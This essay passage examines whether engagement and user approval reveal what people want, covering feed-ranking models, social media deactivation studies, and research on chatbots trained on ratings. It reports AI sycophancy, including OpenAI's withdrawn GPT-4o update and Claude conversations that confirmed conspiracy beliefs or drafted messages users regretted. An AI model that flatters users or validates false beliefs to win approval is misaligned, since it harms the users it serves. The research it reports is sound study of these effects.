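In the regretted-use version of Ruth's life, the video service can make her worse off without changing her wants. She wants to watch for half an hour but watches for three. Suppose the people who run the service sincerely hope to please her. They can see which videos she plays and for how long, but not whether she is glad afterwards. So they take a long evening of watching as a sign that she liked the videos, and they look for more that will keep her watching.

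Most large feeds rank items roughly by predicted engagement, where engagement means observed use such as clicks, watch time and session length. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. This practice assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Amartya Sen attacked it in the 1970s. *Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on his argument to claim that people's behaviour on feeds is a poor guide to which of their own wants they would like to have.

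### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a company that cares only about its users' welfare, not profit, but still harms them because it misreads their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

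The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. She sees items one at a time, and each hooks her impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to continue. While her reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of *v* from each item, and it stays interested after each item with probability *q*. For every item she views, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever she would have done with the time. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its "span".

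A session therefore has two parts. Her reflective interest lasts for 1/(1−*q*) items on average, and she gains *v*−*W* from each. After that she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. This takes another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each of them costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

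Expected net benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

Her reflective self knows all this in advance, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose that *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The company's engineers can make the feed harder to stop watching, or they can find better videos, which raise both *q* and *v*.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
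| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 5/6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Better videos | 0 | 0.933 | 1.533 | 15 | 8 |

Engineers who raise *p* step by step see sessions lengthen from 10 items to 15, so each step looks like an improvement, but the user's benefit falls from 5 to zero. If they raise *p* any further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the most engaging feed gives its users no net benefit.

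The feed with better videos also lengthens sessions from 10 items to 15, but it raises the benefit to 8. The company can't tell these two changes apart from session length, because raising either *p* or *q* makes sessions longer and *v* doesn't affect it. Recording every session wouldn't help either, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, suppose each item were worth 6 to the reflective self. With *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5, a user would get a net benefit of 49. With the two values swapped, she would get 1. She would watch 11 items on average in both cases.

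Some moreishness can be good for her. If the videos that hook people are also somewhat more worth watching, so that *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, her net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The feed that is best for her reflective self therefore leaves her watching one item more than she wanted. Engagement keeps growing until *p* is about 0.9, where she watches nearly 19 items and gains nothing. A service that followed the Regret Button's rule of avoiding everything she might regret would set *p* at 0 and give her slightly less than the best feed would. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the surest way to eliminate regretted use is for people never to visit.

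### Other things a company could measure

To learn which kind of feed it has, a company could survey its users. Surveys are expensive and produce little data compared with clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a small number may be enough to reveal how moreish the content is. For instance, the company could ask users after each session how happy they were with it. If the content's pull on the impulsive self tends to outlast the reflective self's interest (*p* is greater than *q*), then beyond a certain length, longer sessions leave people worse off on average.

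The company could also insert breaks, which give people who are merely hooked a chance to leave. People who are still interested will carry on, so many departures at a break suggest that the content is very moreish. The company could also count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions with fewer people coming back are a bad sign.

Companies already pay attention to whether people come back. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short experiments usually point in the right direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

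The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the controls against clickbait mattered most. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did roughly the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or like tabloid journalism. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In another experiment, Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately returned less relevant results. People put more effort into rewording their searches, which could be mistaken for enthusiasm, and gradually came back less often.

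These cases support Carroll and colleagues' point about clickbait, that a system which looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. But a company that measures return visits is still measuring use. In the model, a user comes back if she expects any net benefit. The user who gets 1 from the very moreish feed returns just as the user who gets 8 does, so her return doesn't show how much better off she could be.

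### People who set limits for themselves

Most users, unlike Ruth, haven't said how long they want to watch, so a researcher who suspects that they watch too much needs evidence besides her own disapproval. In an experiment published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their future screen time that they couldn't easily override. People given this option used their phones substantially less. Someone satisfied with her habits would have had no reason to restrict herself, so the result is good evidence that many people want to use these services less than they do.

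From this and other parts of the experiment, the three economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, which leaves more than two-thirds with some other cause. The estimate depends on their model of how people form habits and resist temptation. It is also an average, and people probably differ greatly.

Allcott and his co-authors also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and take too little account of how habits form. This matters for the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the net benefit can't fall below zero because the reflective self foresees what will happen and stays away. Suppose Ruth's videos last five minutes each, and she wants to watch six but watches 36. If she foresaw the other 30, opening the app would make sense only if each of the six was worth at least six times whatever else she could do with those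 five minutes. That is hard to believe on a Thursday, when the alternative is a rehearsal. She probably expects to stop after half an hour, as she expected to yesterday, and a person who makes that mistake every evening can be worse off for years.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw the two sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

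On average, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets lower than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37). In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets.

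So more use went together with slightly more satisfaction with the feed as a whole, but less satisfaction with its political content. We should expect roughly this if a feed contains both good videos and potato chips. The effects are modest, and the participants, who had volunteered to install a browser extension, were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the audit is evidence against both the view that ranking by engagement gives people what they want and the view that it gives them the opposite.

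Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed people's stated wants. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so that person had rated. Compared with the algorithm's choices, this feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents. The pool of tweets was small, though, and people might have welcomed polite opponents if it had included any.

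Young adults in a study of news feeds didn't shut out the other side in this way. When they arranged their own feeds, they saw about as much from across the political divide, according to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). Randomly generated feeds were also closer to the engagement-maximising feed than theirs were.

### Changing the ranking for six months

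People may prefer a different feed in a survey but be no better off after using it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to most participants' feeds, reordering, replacing or adding posts. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible and politically varied sources.

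Averaged over all five rankings, hostility between supporters of different parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), mainly those who saw the added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X is evidence against the assumption that companies have already found the most engaging feed possible.

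None of the five rankings was based on asking people what they wanted, so the result for well-being doesn't show that ranking by people's wants is useless. Researchers chose the rankings to improve political life, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But the result should lower expectations, because a feed full of admirable material didn't make people feel better, and they liked it a little less.

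*Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds a feed from goals each user states in ordinary language, which is closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. Ruth could use it to ask for videos about instrument-making, and she would probably enjoy them more than what she watches now. But the feed would also have to stop after half an hour, and more enjoyable videos might make stopping harder.

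### Leaving, and wishing that everyone would leave

If users correctly foresaw a platform's net benefit, making them leave it should do them no good. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to do so for only the first week. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

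People who left Facebook for longer felt better by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram for longer felt better by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. In a review the researchers cite, the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

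The small effect offers limited reassurance, because people spent all the time freed from Instagram, and most of the time freed from Facebook, on other apps. Without her video service, Ruth might have found another one. Deactivation also takes away the half-hour that a person wants along with the hours that she doesn't. Mood is also an incomplete measure of benefit, since a person may reasonably value news or contact with friends that doesn't cheer her up. Still, at least for people willing to take part, the experiment rules out the possibility that six weeks on these platforms made the average user much happier than other apps would have.

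People may also stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 and Instagram users $47. By the usual economic reasoning, the platforms were worth at least that much to them.

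The researchers then offered a choice in which every participating student at the university, including the person answering, would deactivate. Now the average TikTok user was willing to pay $28 for this, and the average Instagram user $10. Judged by these answers, 64 per cent of TikTok's users and 48 per cent of Instagram's would have been better off if the platform hadn't existed. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists, gives slightly lower averages for TikTok. Users would need to be paid $55 to leave alone and would pay $24 to have everyone leave.

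The researchers truthfully told students that they would carry out the mass deactivation in the second choice if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45 per cent. To check whether students just enjoyed voting against large technology companies, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. Students still valued those positively, even when everyone would lose them. When asked why they used a platform they wished did not exist, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

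This problem can arise without an impulsive self. A student can think carefully about whether to open TikTok, conclude that she should because all her friends are on it, and be right. In the earlier model, other people's use has reduced *W*, the value of her evening without the app. An assistant that carried out every student's considered choice would keep them all in a situation that many of them would pay to escape. Those students would find the situation bad by their own standards, but asking each of them what she wanted to do next wouldn't reveal this. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the case for taxing or regulating social media is stronger than it seemed, though college students may be more afraid of missing out than most people.

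### Teaching the feed

Ruth might try to train the service by refusing the videos she regrets until it stops suggesting them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm learns from what people start and recommends whatever it expects to hold them longest.

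Suppose a video about instrument-making is worth 10 to Ruth, while celebrity gossip is worth 8 but holds her attention twice as long. Other viewers like gossip, so the algorithm offers it by default. Whenever she refuses it, she gives up 8 now in the hope of getting 10 later. Shirali shows that refusing benefits her only if she looks far enough ahead, and that the minimum is the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. Here that is 10 divided by 2, so she must look more than five recommendations ahead. If the gossip were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten ahead. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she watches the gossip every time, and the company gets the long sessions it wanted.

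A dislike button would help, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If each press lowers her payoff by 1, the minimum falls from five recommendations to three and a half, because she can signal her preference without refusing everything else. The model assumes that she knows what each video is worth to her and that the algorithm has full information about her strategy, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken as advice. But it does show that retraining a feed requires passing up a small pleasure now for a larger one later, which the people who most need to retrain theirs find hard to do.

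### Whose wants count

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that we could describe a user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat those of the reflective self as her "actual" preferences. The formula for net benefit leaves out what the impulsive self gets from the items it likes. If this were included, some of the sessions that count as losses in the table might be gains.

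There are good reasons for this choice in Ruth's case. The limit is her own, and she has stated it. Her reflective self considers the whole evening, including what her impulsive self will do, while her impulsive self reacts only to the video in front of her. People who set screen limits they can't easily undo side with their reflective selves in action as well as in words. The research on wanting and liking also showed that people can be strongly drawn to something without enjoying it. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) accordingly ask policymakers to consider helping users act on their own long-run preferences. Anyone who accepts this standard can say that the video service is bad for Ruth without judging whether music is better than television.

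A hedonist would still want to know how much she enjoys the other two and a half hours. People's stated wants may also partly reflect what they think they ought to say, and the one-sided feed in the Twitter study shows that these wants can be narrow as well as wise. It is therefore debatable whether the reflective self is the real one.

A more practical limitation, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention, is that the model treats users as fixed. Suppose that after another year of long evenings, Ruth sincerely wants, even on reflection, to watch for three hours. Her sessions are as long as before, but none of the time is now unwanted. She says in the survey that she is happy, she carries on after every break, and she comes back the next day. By every measure the company could take, its videos would seem to have improved.

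## Chatbots trained on approval and used for company

The company behind Ruth's video service had to guess from her viewing whether she was glad to have watched. A company that runs a chatbot can ask its users, as happens when ChatGPT and Claude let people rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such a rating seems more likely than a click to come from the reflective self, so it ought to be a better guide to what people want. But people usually rate a reply soon after reading it, and the companion took three years to change Ruth's wants.

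### How ratings become a training signal

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, and then on examples of good replies. Next, they collect people's judgments of its replies and use them to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. The chatbot then writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers now combine these scores with others, such as scores for accuracy and safety, but human feedback is still central.

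Suppose Ruth complains to her companion chatbot that her brother missed her concert. The chatbot could agree that he is selfish or ask whether he knew the date. She prefers the first reply and rates it higher. If a hundred such replies leave her less inclined to phone him, her ratings won't reflect that, because no single reply causes the change and it may not show for weeks. A paid rater couldn't account for it either, since he sees only the conversation in front of him.

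Training a chatbot only on the score of its next reply has an advantage. Unlike the AI that converted Bob to conspiracy theories, the chatbot isn't rewarded for making a user easier to please next month. But if it changes the user anyway, as a side effect, nothing in the training corrects that.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

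The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and released the update because the users had responded well. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

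This is a company's early account of one release, and it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI also didn't report what the update did to people's lives. But before the release it had both users' approval and some testers' doubts as evidence, and the approval was misleading. The testers with doubts were relying on their sense of how a good assistant behaves. The safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. A ban on lying might have caught some of the flattery, because insincere praise is close to a lie, but a chatbot can encourage someone's anger without saying anything false.

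### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied people for long enough to see some of what single ratings miss. They ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults, using five versions of a model that ranged from very warm to cold and formal. To make these versions, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, then added or subtracted that pattern in different amounts.

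In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised which version each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the friendly versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. People didn't find the friendly versions more helpful overall. A company that chose between these models based on first impressions would overestimate how much its users would enjoy the friendly one a month later.

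Attachment grew over the same period. People's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Those who had used a friendly version also rated their wish for AI company in future about 6 points higher. In the second trial, a single conversation with a friendly version had no clear effect on this wish a month later. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical leading model released in 2025 was not much less friendly than those.

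Growing sadness at parting needn't be a bad sign, since old friends are often less exciting than new ones but harder to lose. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy friendship the benefits deepen along with the attachment. In their trial, people felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it as the weeks passed. This decline was faster with the friendlier versions, although those still scored higher on average.

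The researchers also used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. After a month, people who used friendly versions had the same emotional health as those who used cold ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05), and about the same social health (a difference of 0.04). A friendly conversation improved people's mood straight afterwards, but this effect shrank over the month.

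People who discussed personal matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were doing about as well as people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was doing better. So talking to the AI about their problems may have kept them from improving without making them worse. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker than the others, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

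Kirk and colleagues then applied the distinction between wanting and liking to individual participants. They measured wanting by sadness at parting from the AI, and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging it was. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0 per cent of participants, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. Both rose in 45.2 per cent, both fell in 18.1 per cent, and liking rose but wanting did not in 13.8 per cent.

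The 23.0 per cent includes people who used the cold versions, so friendliness can't account for all of it. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, one more in every 11 did. Wanting rose in about 68 per cent of people and liking fell in about 41 per cent. If the two were unrelated, about 28 per cent would be expected to show both changes, rather than 23.0 per cent, so wanting and liking moved together more often than chance would predict. Sadness at losing something is an imperfect measure of the compulsive wanting seen in Berridge's rats.

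The largest group came to both like and want the AI more. They may simply have found something they enjoyed. But Ruth would also be in this group in the version of her life where the companion makes her like her new evenings as well as want them.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the trial can show what friendliness caused, but it had no group that went without AI for the month, so it can't show what that would have done. Its main result on health is that people became more attached to the friendly versions but were no better off for it.

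### Approval from people with distorted beliefs

Some people have already come to agree with a chatbot by the time they rate it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. In some, Claude agreed that a user was the target of an organised conspiracy. In others, it called a user's partner a narcissist, or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

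Severe risks were rare. The most common was a risk of false beliefs, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Approval was above average for conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions. But it was well below average where the text showed that users had actually acted on distorted values or taken actions that didn't fit their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it, "it wasn't me". Where the text showed that users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed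 above average. These users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money, but most kept their false beliefs.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who regret what they did are unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs-up. They also took remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs that someone had adopted a belief, and people who say that are probably pleased. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Transcripts alone also can't show that Claude caused a belief, since some users arrived with suspicions and asked it to confirm them.

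Still, the contrast shows when we can rely on people's own verdicts. Someone who regrets a message can complain about it because she still has the values it went against. Someone who has come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her thinks the assistant has been a great help, because she judges it by that belief. Her approval would count in its favour, although she is worse off by a standard she accepts herself, since she wants to know the truth about her colleagues. Somebody else can investigate whether they are spying without a theory of the good life. Nothing similar can be investigated in the changed-wants version of Ruth's life, where her beliefs about the companion are true and she approves of it because of wants it gave her.

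Users' approval of risky conversations doesn't automatically make a chatbot produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues created 360 prompts that invited troubling replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. Selecting more strictly didn't much change how common troubling replies were, so on this test the preference model neither strongly favoured them nor screened them out.

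### Flattery and other people

Friends and family can correct what a flattering chatbot tells people, but only if people still go to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies of how a chatbot's flattery affects these relationships. The studies compared a version of GPT-4o that affirmed people's views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives.

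In one of the shorter studies, 592 people described a personal problem, discussed it with one of the two versions, and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to the flattering version, the neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. People who used the flattering version became nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. They didn't spend less time with others, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version.

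Users' comparison of the AI with people seems to explain some of this. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the flattering version. Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether flattery might have turned users against the people they had been arguing with, but in a separate experiment, a single flattering conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more.

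Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, flattery probably caused the drop in satisfaction. But the drop is small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People also felt better right after talking to the flattering version than after the others, although the study found no difference between the versions in people's general emotional well-being.

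Lower satisfaction doesn't always mean that someone is worse off. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, people became less satisfied because they had come to want more, and he thought they might be better off. Someone who finds her friends poor listeners after three weeks of a chatbot's flattery may also have learned to expect more. But her friends could meet this standard only if they had no troubles of their own and never disagreed with her, so it is more likely to spoil the friendships she has than to lead her to better ones.

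In another study, 500 people briefly tried the flattering, neutral and challenging versions without being told which was which. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the flattering one as the version they would most like to keep talking to. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. A company that let people choose a style after a short trial would probably flatter most of them.

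### Companions and loneliness

The participants in these trials talked to an AI because researchers asked them to. People who seek out an AI companion themselves may have more to gain, especially if they are lonely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite studies in which chatbots improved people's mood for a short time, reduced loneliness and helped to prevent suicide. They also cite good results from chatbots designed for psychological support. Julian De Freitas and colleagues have reported that AI companions reduce loneliness, and other researchers have found that these companions help people feel heard.

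Such benefits count even if they don't last. An hour's relief from loneliness is good for the person who has it, and preventing one suicide could outweigh a great many slightly less satisfying conversations with friends. But short experiments can't show whether the relief lasts or whether people gradually see less of each other. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that found both comfort and possible later harm, and the effects depended heavily on context.

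Zhang's own study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. About 12 per cent said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than the others, and the difference was greater among those who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. Overall, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

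People with fewer close ties were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for company, but this didn't appear to make up for having fewer friends. People who used chatbots this way were doing worse, but the survey can't show why. Using a chatbot for company may lower well-being, or unhappy people may be more likely to want one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their later well-being. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and in the second survey they spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. These indirect links were very small, 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

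Chatbot use may have replaced time these people would have spent with friends, or people who saw little of their friends may have kept using chatbots. The study can't show which happened, because the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey. About 63 per cent of the original participants dropped out, many because they had left the recruitment site, and those with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this as far as they could. Another year-long study found links in both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that lonely people were more likely to seek a chatbot's company, which may then have made them lonelier.

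Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a randomised trial, which is better evidence about cause. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted another new student every day, chatted with an AI designed to be a supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The AI did no better than the journal. Loneliness among the students who texted a person fell by around nine per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

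This missing benefit doesn't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier. How much people give up by talking to one also depends on what else they could have done. A new student is surrounded by others hoping to make friends, so an evening with a chatbot may use up time that could have led to a friendship. Someone who is housebound and has nobody to text gives up much less. The trial also doesn't rule out the brief comfort that other studies have found, since Li accepts in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that short conversations with chatbots can help straight away. The doubt is whether daily conversations make people less lonely over time.

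### Two weeks without a chatbot

Most people don't use general assistants like ChatGPT mainly for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users, about 84 per cent of whom used it mostly for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of 36 AI services.

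Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks. These people also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but they didn't work noticeably longer or shorter hours. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. Their mood and wider well-being showed no clear change. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but how much they used it each day made no difference.

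Of the studies here, this one gives the most direct evidence that ordinary use of AI can make people lonelier than they would be without it. Loneliness is unpleasant, and most lonely people would like more company, so this is a small loss, not just a missing benefit. But the loss is in one part of life, and there is no sign that people's lives were worse overall.

The evidence for it isn't strong either. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group did not finish the final survey. Participants knew what they had given up, and may have made a special effort to see people. They also had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the experiment probably missed those who would find it hardest to stop.

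Zhao and colleagues asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42 per cent described little or no change, and a similar number described an improvement. Nearly 8 per cent said they had turned to other people for help or conversation they would normally have got from an AI. Some asked colleagues for ideas or their families for recipes.

In the shrunken-aims version of her life, Ruth asks her assistant for recipes too. She only wants something to cook, and it gives her good recipes, so she would rate every answer highly. Her brother might also have had a recipe, but she would have had to phone him for it.

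## Judging the outcome by the person's own standards

A good rating for a recipe shows that Ruth got one thing she asked for. She may also have wants that no recipe satisfies, such as wanting to be the sort of sister who phones. If so, someone who thinks her life has gone wrong can point to a conflict between what she gets and what she cares about. He doesn't need to tell her what a good life is, so she can't dismiss the criticism as somebody else's taste.

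Philosophers and economists have looked for such a conflict in five places: a person's wants about her own wants, her wants about her life as a whole, what she would want if she knew more, what she agreed to beforehand, and what she thinks afterwards. Each gives an internal test, which judges an outcome by standards the person holds, once held, or would hold on reflection.

### Wants about one's own wants

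Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people differ from other animals in caring which of their wants move them to act. He called a want about our own wants a second-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but be determined never to take it. Frankfurt was most interested in a stronger kind, wanting a particular want to be the one that moves us to act.

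Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, struggles against it and loses. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his wants he ends up acting on. Records of how much of the drug each man takes might look the same.

In the version of her life where she regrets using the service, Ruth is like the unwilling addict. She wants to watch another video, but she doesn't want that desire to determine how she spends the evening, so we can object to the service on her behalf.

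Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argues that a want can count towards someone's welfare even if she would rather not have it. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since a state he didn't dislike wouldn't be painful. If unwelcome desires didn't count, his pain couldn't be bad for him. Discounting unwelcome wants would be a mistake with grief too. Ruth may wish that she missed her brother less, but an assistant that therefore ignored her missing him would be ignoring what is wrong.

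Gary Watson raised a different objection in 1975. A second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have authority over the rest. If a third-order desire has to approve it, the same question arises about that one. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her wants. But a commitment also has causes. Friedman's obedient woman, who wants to be rid of her wish to leave the dishes, may be fully committed to obedience because of her upbringing. Ruth's companion changes her desires at both levels at once, so that she wants her new evenings and is pleased to want them, which makes her willing by Frankfurt's classification.

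### Wants about a whole life

Parfit tries to base a want's authority on its scope. In his example of the pleasureless drug, he says he will make your life go better by injecting you with it. You will crave the drug each morning, but the craving isn't unpleasant in itself and hurts only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. You will have ample supplies, so you never have to wait that long, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

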